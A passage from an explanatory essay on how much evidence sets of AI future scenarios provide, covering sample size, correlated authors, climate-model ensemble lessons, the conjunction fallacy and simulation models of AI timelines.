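The typical error for n independent stories is √(p(1−p)/n), as for any random draws, where p is the event's probability. For a 30% event, that is about 20 percentage points with five stories and 6.5 with fifty.

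A small set of scenarios is especially weak evidence about events that appear in none of them. Suppose none of five independently sampled scenarios includes a war over Taiwan. If the true probability of war were 45%, none of the five would include one about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the sample therefore rules out only probabilities above about 45%.

| Independent random stories | Typical error for a 30% event | Upper limit for an event in none of them |
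|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | 45% |
| 10 | 14 points | 26% |
| 20 | 10 points | 14% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 6% |
| 300 | 2.6 points | 1% |

Estimating the probability of a 30% event with a typical error of 5 percentage points requires 84 stories. A 95% chance of including a 1% event at least once requires about 300. Estimating what follows an event requires even more stories. If a government takes over an AI company in five of fifty stories, only those five can show what happens after a takeover.

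### When stories share a source

These figures assume that the stories are independent, so that knowing what happens in one doesn't help to predict what happens in another. Writers who read the same reports and talk to the same people will tend to include the same events. If every pair of stories has a correlation of ρ, their errors no longer cancel out as well, and the variance of the share is 1 + (n−1)ρ times as large. The n stories are then only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

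effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Twenty stories with a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about two, independent stories. Adding more stories barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

For example, suppose twenty writers each decide whether a government takes over an AI company in their story. Each has a 71% chance of following one influential earlier scenario, and otherwise makes an independent random draw. Any two writers both follow the earlier scenario about half the time (0.71² ≈ 0.5), so their choices have a correlation of 0.5. Even if the earlier scenario was a fair random draw, the typical error in estimating the probability of a 30% event rises from 10 percentage points to 33. If none of the twenty stories contains a takeover, the probability of a takeover could still be about 40%, compared with 14% if the stories were independent.

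Even if each writer follows the earlier scenario only half the time, the correlation between stories is 0.25, and the twenty stories count as only about 3.5 independent ones.

Ana's 1,000 stories are independent evidence about her beliefs, but only one opinion about the world.

### Related climate models

Climate scientists have studied this problem for decades because they pool projections from models built by different research groups. In 2001, Räisänen and Palmer estimated the probability of an event by counting how many of 17 climate models produced it, weighting each model equally.

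Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, explain why collections of climate models are called "ensembles of opportunity". The organizers accept results from any group willing to contribute, so which models take part depends on interest, funding and computing power. The sampling is "neither systematic nor random", and the next collection could give different probabilities even if nobody had learned anything new about the climate.

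The models are also related, because research groups tune them to the same observations, use similar approximations and sometimes borrow whole components. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti, Masson and Gettelman, 2013) found that most models in a new generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other groups' models. Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell point out in *A Representative Democracy to reduce interdependency in a multi-model ensemble* that duplicated code can bias both the average and the spread, and makes the sample look larger than it is.

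Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They compared the 24 models' errors in simulating 35 features of the climate from 1979 to 1999, such as rainfall and cloud cover. Their measure would give 24 if the errors were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. After removing the error pattern that the models had in common, they got between 7.5 and 9. When they left the common errors in, one of their two methods gave only 3 to 4. They estimated that one more model would add 1 to 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

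A newer collection of climate models can be larger without being more diverse. *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread* (Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues, 2022) grouped models into families by how similar their simulated temperatures and air pressures were. The 29 models of an older generation formed 20 families, while the 37 models of the next formed 19. In the newer generation, models that predicted a lot of warming had more close relatives, so weighting each family equally lowered the median estimate of eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide by 0.43°C.

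### What weighting can fix

One early method gave climate models more weight if they matched the past climate and if their projections agreed with those of other models. Tebaldi and Knutti show that using these weights instead of equal ones lowered the estimated chance of Mediterranean winters warming by more than 3°C by the end of the century from 33% to 1%. Critics objected that the models might agree because of what they shared, and by 2007 the method's developers were revising it to stop giving extra weight for agreement.

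Later methods penalize similarity instead. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, used weights of the form

weight = performance / (1 + similarity to other models)

An exact copy of a model adds 1 to the denominator of its weight, so two identical models would each get half the weight. A less similar model adds a fraction. One Japanese model resembled so few others that this correction more than doubled its weight.

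To test the method, the researchers treated each of 27 older models in turn as the real climate. They set the weights using that model's simulation of 1980 to 2014, then compared the weighted projection with the same model's simulated future. The median improvement in skill was 12 to 22%, depending on the period and emissions, but weighting made the projection worse in about 15% of cases.

With real observations, the weights cut the average warming projected by the end of the century under high emissions from 4.1 to 3.7°C. This was mainly because several of the hottest models matched the past poorly; the correction for similarity contributed much less. Removing duplicates stops one family of models from counting too much, but Brunner and colleagues still needed observations to judge which families to trust more. AI scenario writers have far fewer observations to use.

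Choosing only the best-performing models is risky because they may be closely related and share the same faults. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) cites a test in which a subset chosen for performance alone could do worse than a random one.

The same review points out that models should agree wherever observations settle the matter, so agreement alone doesn't prove that they are copies. Independence matters where the evidence leaves room for different answers. Ten AI scenarios that all have most advanced chips coming from Taiwan are describing the current industry. But if all ten have superintelligence arriving within a year of automated AI research, it matters a great deal how many of the writers reached that conclusion separately.

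### Links between AI scenario authors

People who write AI scenarios often know and read one another. CFG is unusually open about its sources. It took early ideas about what to track, such as the supply of computing power and competition between developers, from Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like*. It generally used the projections in *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its estimates of the largest AI training runs. Its team also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members meet regularly to share ideas and criticize each other's scenarios.

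The experts who gave CFG feedback included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who later led the work on the OECD's four scenarios. Kokotajlo also gave feedback on the RAND study by Sarma and colleagues. Treating each of these publications as a separate opinion would therefore count some people's views several times.

These links are more likely to mean that the authors share a sense of which questions matter than that they copied one another's conclusions. CFG's scenarios run from a plateau to a rapid takeoff, and CFG sought out experts on Chinese AI policy, biosecurity and other subjects. Two groups of authors could disagree about whether AI progress stalls and still both assume that the important actors are a few large companies and the US and Chinese governments.

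The effective number of scenarios therefore depends on the question. Similarly, Pennell and Reichler found that 24 climate models were equivalent to between about 3 and about 15 independent ones, depending on which feature of the climate they compared. They could calculate this because they had observations for all 35 features. Nobody can yet measure errors in the same way for scenarios about 2030, so any value of ρ for them is a guess.

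Scenarios within one set can also be related by design. CFG used the same opening text for some of its scenarios, up to the event where they diverge. This makes that event's effect easier to see, but the shared opening is only one guess about the next few years, no matter how many scenarios begin with it.

Shared assumptions affect forecasts as well as stories. Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI forecasting relies on "a narrow set of methods and disciplinary perspectives", and suggest bringing in historians of technology, econometricians and others to find blind spots. They also note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They consider this agreement a stronger signal because the methods are independent, though they add that all of them have significant limitations.

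Forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models are probably only partly independent. Survey respondents and bettors can read the models' forecasts, and everyone has seen the same AI systems come out. They may all be right to expect AGI sooner because of those systems, but three groups reacting to the same news provide less evidence than three groups with separate information.

### Giving weights to chosen extremes

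Authors can also make their scenarios differ on purpose. This avoids near-copies, but the share of scenarios with a given outcome then reflects the authors' choices and needs correcting.

Suppose Ana gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance. She writes ten stories, and makes five of them end in catastrophe because she wants to study how one might happen. A company hides a serious AI accident in four of the five catastrophic stories and in one of the other five. A simple count would put the probability of a hidden accident at 50%. To recover what Ana believes, each group of stories has to count in proportion to the probability she gives it:

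0.1 × 4/5 + 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 26%

The weights also lower the estimated probability of catastrophe given a hidden accident, to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. Counting the stories equally would give 80%, because four of the five stories with a hidden accident end in catastrophe. A hidden accident is still a real warning sign, since 31% is about three times Ana's original 10%.

Ana had a good reason to write so many catastrophic stories. If she had drawn ten stories at random, there would have been a 35% chance that none of them was catastrophic. Writing more of them gave her extra detail, but it made her overall estimate less precise because five stories now carry 90% of the weight. Her 26% estimate has a typical error of about 16 points, compared with 14 points for ten random draws.

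The 10% and 90% are Ana's judgment and can't be worked out from the stories. If Ben reads the same stories but thinks catastrophe has a 30% chance, he gets 38% for a hidden accident. Someone who puts catastrophe at 1% gets about 21%. Any choice of weights gives an answer between 20% and 80%, the shares in the two groups.

Even this range holds only if Ana drew the stories at random within each group. If she put hidden accidents into the catastrophe stories because they make a better plot, the 80% is wrong, and reweighting the groups won't correct it.

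### Futures that nobody wrote

A scenario set's coverage is how much of the range of real possibilities it includes. Weights can change how much each scenario counts, but they can't add a possibility that is missing from the set.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) warned that the spread of climate models didn't necessarily cover the full range of uncertainty, because nobody had designed the collection as a sample. For example, Tebaldi and Knutti note that the main models of the time put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide between about 2 and 4.5°C, while most studies that used simpler models or varied the settings of a single model found a substantial chance of more than 4.5°C, perhaps even 6°C or more. None of the main models came close to 6°C, so no set of weights on them could have given that value any probability.

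A missing possibility may turn out to be unlikely. Some of the next decade's climate models produced much more warming, and Brunner and colleagues gave several of them low weights after comparing them with observations. They could make that comparison only because the models existed.

Tebaldi and Knutti partly blame how scientists develop models. Once a group has a version that fits the observations, it rarely looks for another that fits equally well but predicts a different future. The collection therefore consists of what Merrifield and colleagues call "best guesses".

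Collections of AI scenarios underrepresent unlikely events if each author writes the most likely story. If twenty authors independently give a war over Taiwan a 10% chance, all of them leave it out. If each had instead drawn one story at random, according to the probabilities they assign, about two of the twenty would have included a war.

Authors also exclude some futures deliberately. CFG removed every combination in which the US and China are in an escalating AI race but AI can't yet greatly speed up AI research. It called such a race unrealistic because it thought governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority unless AI had that ability. But governments could start racing because they expect AI to gain that ability soon. A reader who thinks this will probably happen can't express that view by reweighting CFG's scenarios.

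Outside reviewers can identify some of the outcomes that a set of scenarios misses. CFG's draft assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in open conflict. After reviewers suggested that rival powers might settle into a long standoff, CFG included both endings. While CFG was still working on the scenarios, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others released competitive models that anyone could download. In response, CFG added an ending to its Take-off scenario in which more developers, in more countries, have advanced AI.

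Someone who can estimate a scenario set's coverage can at least put limits on a probability. Suppose a set covers 80% of the possibilities, and an event has a 25% chance within that part. The covered futures contribute 0.8 × 25% = 20 percentage points. The event might happen in none of the missing futures or in all of them, so its overall probability is between 20% and 40%. If the set covers only half of the possibilities, the range widens to 12.5%–62.5%. The coverage figure, like Ana's 10%, has to come from outside the stories.

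## How detailed stories change judgments of probability

Someone has to judge how much weight to give each scenario in a set and how much to leave for outcomes the set omits. That person has usually just read the scenarios, and reading a detailed story about an event tends to make the event seem more likely.

### More detail, less probability

Adding a detail to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. A government takeover of an AI company after a cyberattack is one kind of takeover, so it can't be more likely than a takeover of any kind. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), whether or not the two events are related.

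People often judge a description to be more likely when detail is added, although added detail can't make it more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described an imaginary woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

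Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits Linda, and that "feminist" improves the fit. When they left out the personality sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the probabilities correctly.

The students may have misread the question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", "bank teller" could seem to mean one who isn't a feminist. If they read it that way, the 85% made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions of the question.

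| Version of the question | People | Share judging the feminist bank teller likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable description | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each description from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Same ratings, but "a bank teller whether or not" she is a feminist | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which description to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
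| Rate each description from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with statistics courses | 36% |

The "whether or not" version rules out this misreading, and the error rate fell from 82% to 57%. Misreading therefore probably explains some of the original errors but not most of them. Other psychologists have continued to argue that answers to such problems depend heavily on how people interpret the wording.

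Experts in the subject made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. On average, 91% ranked a pair of symptoms, one typical of the illness and one very unusual, as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that the patient could have other symptoms too, so they hadn't taken the unusual symptom alone to mean that the typical one was absent.

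### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Tversky and Kahneman used the same design for a question about oil and for one about a flood, which 245 students had answered in April 1982.

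| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate for the outcome alone | Estimate for cause and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. On the diplomatic question, the forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as probable as its ending alone.

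The objection about wording is weaker here, because each person saw only one version. A person who was asked only about a suspension of relations had no reason to read it as "a suspension without an invasion of Poland".

But the experiment doesn't show which estimate was wrong. The 0.47% may have been too high, or the 0.14% may have been too low because those forecasters hadn't thought of Poland. In that case, reading the story would have improved their forecast. Relations survived 1983, but that is almost no help in judging between two estimates that were both below 1%.

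### Confusing a reaction with a story

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely the cause and effect are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate for the whole story.

In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack before 2030. They think a government would take over a leading AI company in 50% of the futures with an attack and 10% of the others. Their beliefs imply:

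- Attack, then takeover: 0.2 × 50% = 10%
- Takeover of any kind: 10% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

Someone reading a story in which an attack leads to a takeover is likely to ask whether a government would really react that way. This reader puts the chance at 50%. If that answer moves their estimate for the whole story a quarter of the way from 10% toward 50%, the estimate reaches 20%, and the story now seems more likely to them than a takeover of any kind.

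A pair of questions about a health survey supports this account. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55. Age is a plausible cause of heart attacks, and 58% made the error of choosing the longer description. A second group answered a version in which one man had had the heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55. Only 29% made the error, although the probabilities of a heart attack and of being over 55 were the same.

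Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students ranked, by likelihood, the findings police might make about a businessman with a smuggling conviction. 23% ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". AI scenarios are full of motives like this, since writers have to explain why a president or a company acts as it does. The explanation may make the action much easier to believe, even though it rules out every other reason for it.

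Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but warned that using them as the main way to assess probabilities "can be highly misleading". They admitted designing their problems to produce errors, so an 85% error rate on the Linda problem doesn't mean that people misjudge 85% of the stories they read.

### Asking how many out of 100

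In another version of the health survey, students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. A small change in format prevented many of these errors.

Tversky and Kahneman then described the survey as covering 100 men and asked how many fell into each group. The error rate dropped to 25%. When students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 before estimating the overlap, the error rate fell to 11%.

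Tversky and Kahneman believe that thinking about individual people makes it easier to see that one group is part of another. Critics attribute at least part of the improvement to clearer wording. The format is useful either way. However, it succeeded with a survey of 100 men, and it may not work as well for forecasts of 2030, because readers would have to imagine 100 possible futures.

### Splitting an outcome into parts

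In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account called support theory. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence a person finds for it. The judged probability that A will happen rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

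Splitting A into specific, non-overlapping cases tends to increase its total support, because people remember cases they had overlooked or find the named ones more vivid:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In one experiment, students estimated on average that 58% of deaths had natural causes. Other students estimated the shares due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

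Suppose "a government takes over an AI company" has a support of 2 in a reader's mind and "no takeover" has 8, so the reader judges the probability of a takeover to be 2/10, or 20%. The reader then sees scenarios describing a takeover after a cyberattack, one during a war and one to rescue a bankrupt company. If these have supports of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the total support for a takeover is now 3, and its judged probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. The reader has learned nothing new about governments or companies unless they had overlooked one of the three routes.

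The effect should be strongest when authors split only the good or only the bad outcomes into detailed scenarios. A set with four detailed disasters and a single line about things going well gives readers many more reasons to expect disaster. The UK government's first set of AI scenarios left out largely benign futures. Support theory predicts that reading it would raise people's estimates of the probability of bad outcomes, even if they knew why the benign futures were missing.

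### Experts who gave Canada 158%

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In a study published in 1978 by the psychologist John Carroll, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Carter victory was more likely than did people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied whether the same thing happens to experts who work through scenarios. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which political experts imagined many ways Canada might break up and many futures for Japan's economy. Scenario consultants recommend such exercises as a cure for overconfidence.

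Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%, according to a summary of the findings by Econlib (2006). Each future had come to seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered their probabilities for the others to compensate. They had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

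Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but those judging their own specialty were the most affected by the exercises. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss the odd hypotheticals. Their resistance may have had little to do with skill at handling probabilities. Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that experts with strong theoretical commitments were also more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way.

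In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book, LeCompte reports that the probabilities rose more for scenarios of change than for the status quo, more for experts than for well-informed people from other fields, and more when the scenarios were more detailed.

Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total for Canada back to 100%, but it wouldn't undo the change in the experts' views. In an invented example, an expert starts with these probabilities and raises all of them during the exercise, the unlikely ones by the largest proportion:

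| Future | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 60% | 70% | 44% |
| Quebec leaves | 30% | 53% | 34% |
| Canada breaks into several parts | 10% | 35% | 22% |

The expert now follows the rules of probability again, but thinks a breakup into several parts is more than twice as likely as before. Something similar seems to have happened to the foxes. According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs mostly returned to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the relative probabilities they had reached during the exercise.

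There is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate. Canada stayed together, so anyone who raised the probability of a breakup did worse on that question, but one outcome can't show whether 10% or 22% was better calibrated. The total of 158% is much stronger evidence of a problem, because no outcome could make those probabilities right.

Tetlock also found a benefit to scenario exercises. People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were, which makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Scenario exercises about how things had looked at the time partly corrected the experts' memories of what they had forecast.

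Forecasters can learn to avoid giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A later forecasting tournament gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls this training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked. The scenario course covered best and worst cases but, unlike an exercise in which experts only imagine one future after another, it also taught that the probabilities of all the options must total 100%.

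### When stories widen a range

The same effect may help overconfident people. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher and scenario consultant, argued in 1993 that scenarios could use one bias to correct another. If a vivid story makes a neglected outcome seem more likely, someone whose range of expectations is too narrow may widen it.

In Schoemaker's experiments, and in a 1996 study by Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek, participants estimated the future value of a quantity if business continued as usual. They also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the true value. They did this before and after a simulated scenario exercise. The researchers took a wider range as a sign of greater perceived uncertainty. Schoemaker found that scenarios could widen ranges that had been too narrow.

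Widening a forecaster's ranges improves calibration only if they were too narrow before. Suppose a forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve. Making every range 50% wider raises that share to about 79%, much closer to 90%. If the ranges had already contained the true value 90% of the time, the same change would raise the share to about 99%, and the forecaster would be underconfident. Tetlock's experts may have been closer to the second case on Canada, at least in the sense that their probabilities were consistent before the exercise.

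The words planners use also affect how wide a range people give. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), tested this on 264 university graduates recruited online. After a short training session, participants looked at diagrams of the forces driving COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They saw the current figures, 2,989 deaths a month and a median price of £264,244, then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones. Each person saw a simple diagram for one topic and a complex one for the other.

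| Prompt | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,000 | £213,000 | 39,900 | 10,100 |
| Plausible | £100,000 | £83,000 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Probable | £66,000 | £85,000 | 5,100 | 5,200 |

The numbers are the average distances between the low and high values. For house prices, asking for surprising values roughly doubled the range. The result for deaths is less convincing because a few enormous answers appear to have raised the average to 39,900, given that the standard deviation in that group was about 124,000. With the complex diagram, people who were asked for surprising values gave a slightly narrower range than people who were asked for plausible ones.

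"Plausible" ranges were somewhat wider than "probable" ranges for house prices, but the difference for deaths could easily have been chance. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants clearly distinguished "surprising" from the other two words, but distinguished "plausible" from "probable" less well. Some planners ask for plausible outcomes because they think asking about probability keeps people too close to the past, but they may be getting roughly the probable outcomes anyway.

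Derbyshire and colleagues measured only how wide the ranges were. They couldn't have tested the ranges for calibration in the usual way. A 90% range should miss the truth one time in ten, but "surprising" doesn't correspond to any stated probability, so there is no expected miss rate to compare against. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, while a real scenario workshop may bring experts together for several days.

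### What this means for readers of AI scenarios

The people in these experiments made judgments about bank tellers, diplomatic crises, Canadian politics and house prices, mostly from a few sentences. None of them read a 70-page AI scenario such as *AI 2027*, so the size of the effect on readers of such a scenario is uncertain. It could be larger than in the experiments, because the story includes far more causes, motives and dates, or smaller, because a long story gives sceptical readers more to disagree with.

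Researchers could measure how a detailed scenario changes probability judgments by randomly assigning people to read the whole scenario, a plain list of its main claims, or an unrelated text. Everyone would estimate the same probabilities before reading, just after, and a month later. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of the story from the effect of the evidence in it. Readers in either group may change their estimates because they learned something, so a shift alone would not show an error.

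Until then, the best guess is that a detailed story presented without alternatives raises readers' confidence in its outcome. Adding a second ending, as the *AI 2027* team did, is a sensible response, but Tetlock's results suggest that readers may then raise their probabilities for both endings and neglect futures that resemble neither. Asking readers to divide 100% between the two endings and "something else" would at least show them that raising both leaves less for other futures.

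Pairs of opposed extremes may also falsely reassure readers, who could reasonably assume that the truth lies between a very fast and a very slow future. If the writers considered only plausible extremes, the experiment on house prices suggests that the pair may cover a much narrower range than it seems to. Also considering surprising values is an easy way to widen the range, though someone still has to decide how probable those values are.

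Readers can guard against the conjunction fallacy by also counting the futures in which the event happens some other way. The reader who gave a cyberattack a 20% chance could imagine 100 futures, 20 with an attack and 80 without. If a takeover happens in 10 of the 20 and in 8 of the 80, the story accounts for 10 of the 18 takeovers. The reader needs to consider the other 8 even if nobody has written a scenario about them.

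## Simulation models that draw many AI timelines

A computer can simulate thousands of AI futures, far more than most people would read, if someone writes equations for how AI progresses. In each run, it draws inputs such as the growth rate of computing power at random and calculates when AI reaches certain milestones. This method is closer to a weather ensemble than any other way of generating AI futures.

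One of the most detailed examples is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the model the group released alongside *AI 2027*. It has 33 adjustable inputs, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, which measures the time horizons that the AI Futures Model relies on.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The model tracks AI progress through effective compute:

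effective compute = training computing power × software efficiency

If a company trains a system with four times as much computing power and uses methods that need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises twelvefold.

The model's first stage ends when AI has automated coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. To estimate when that happens, the model extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a length the forecaster considers sufficient. AI does more and more of the coding along the way. That speeds up research, which raises effective compute and so lets AI do still more of the coding.

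Several things limit this feedback. If AI does 90% of the coding instantly and people still do the other 10% at their old pace, the work goes only ten times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, however quickly they can program them. And each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort / (software efficiency)^β

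If β is 0.5, then after software has become 100 times as efficient, researchers need ten times as much effort to keep it improving at the same rate.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. This stage ends when AI makes all human AI researchers obsolete. In the third, AI systems improve AI by themselves until they reach superintelligence or run into limits.

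The third stage can take months or many years, depending on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas run out. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, published results with his own inputs. In the median case, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the runs, each doubling would take less time than the last.

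### One run, then thousands

In an invented and much simpler model, AI systems can do one-hour tasks today, and their time horizon doubles every five months. They can automate coding once they handle tasks that take a person a year of work, or about 2,000 hours. That requires 11 doublings, so in this run they automate coding after 55 months.

The forecaster is unsure of both numbers. Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be four, five or seven months, and the required horizon is equally likely to be six weeks, one year or eight years of work. There are nine equally likely runs:

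| Doubling time | Six weeks of work (8 doublings) | One year (11 doublings) | Eight years (14 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 months | 44 months | 56 months |
| 5 months | 40 months | 55 months | 70 months |
| 7 months | 56 months | 77 months | 98 months |

The median is 56 months. Three of the nine runs automate coding within four years, so the model gives that a 33% chance.

The AI Futures Model does the same with many more inputs. With every input set to Lifland's median, it reached a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in December 2031. With randomly drawn inputs, half of the runs reached the Automated Coder by late 2030, but it took until 2062 for 90% to do so.

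Some inputs are correlated. The model includes the assumption that if AI gets better at coding quickly, it probably gains research taste quickly too. This is partly why runs with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs. In 17% of all runs, each doubling would take less than about 70% as long as the one before. The share is 35% among runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

### Other ways to date automated coding

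Nobody knows what time horizon an AI needs before it can automate coding. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, impressed him. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this change, new test results and a shorter estimated doubling time together moved his median date for the Automated Coder by about a year and a half.

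In August 2026 the group added two methods that don't depend on a required time horizon (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The one they prefer uses "uplift", which is how many times faster an AI company's programmers work with AI than without it. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at roughly regular intervals.

They also give a version with only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20x uplift. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On these estimates, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

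The evidence for these inputs is weak. METR measured an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff, surveyed by their employer, put their own uplift at 4x on average. The three-input version gives September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4x and spring 2030 with 1.04x.

The doubling time is also uncertain. The estimate relies partly on a rise from 1.25x to 4x between two Anthropic surveys seven months apart. The AI Futures Project notes in a footnote that the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean. Some of the increase may come from comparing different groups and averages.

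The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points that AI has gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The authors extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Each author weights the three methods, giving uplift the most weight, and the model combines them into one distribution.

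All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The methods are less independent than they appear, since he chose the inputs for all three and they share the same simulation of how effective compute grows. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have subconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views. Lifland, however, saw the results of the three-input version before setting his inputs for uplift.

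### The shape of the curve can matter more than the inputs

In the invented model above, every doubling of the time horizon took equally long. Suppose instead that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that growth is faster than exponential. The other inputs stay the same:

| First doubling | 8 doublings | 11 doublings | 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 23 months | 27 months | 31 months |
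| 5 months | 28 months | 34 months | 39 months |
| 7 months | 40 months | 48 months | 54 months |

The slowest of these runs takes 54 months, less than the median of 56 months in the first table. Running the model more times with only one of these shapes would not show a forecaster that the other shape gives a very different answer.

The real model is also sensitive to this choice. Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. According to METR, changing how much easier or harder each doubling becomes could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

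The strongest criticism of this kind of growth is in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a 2025 review of the group's previous model by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. That model gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the doublings take 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... months, and infinitely many of them take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. As titotal points out, the curve therefore becomes infinite on the same date whatever time horizon it starts from.

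A Reddit user tested the effect by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although its median was 2035. The model also used exactly 10% in every run, so its uncertainty range did not reflect uncertainty about one of its most influential numbers.

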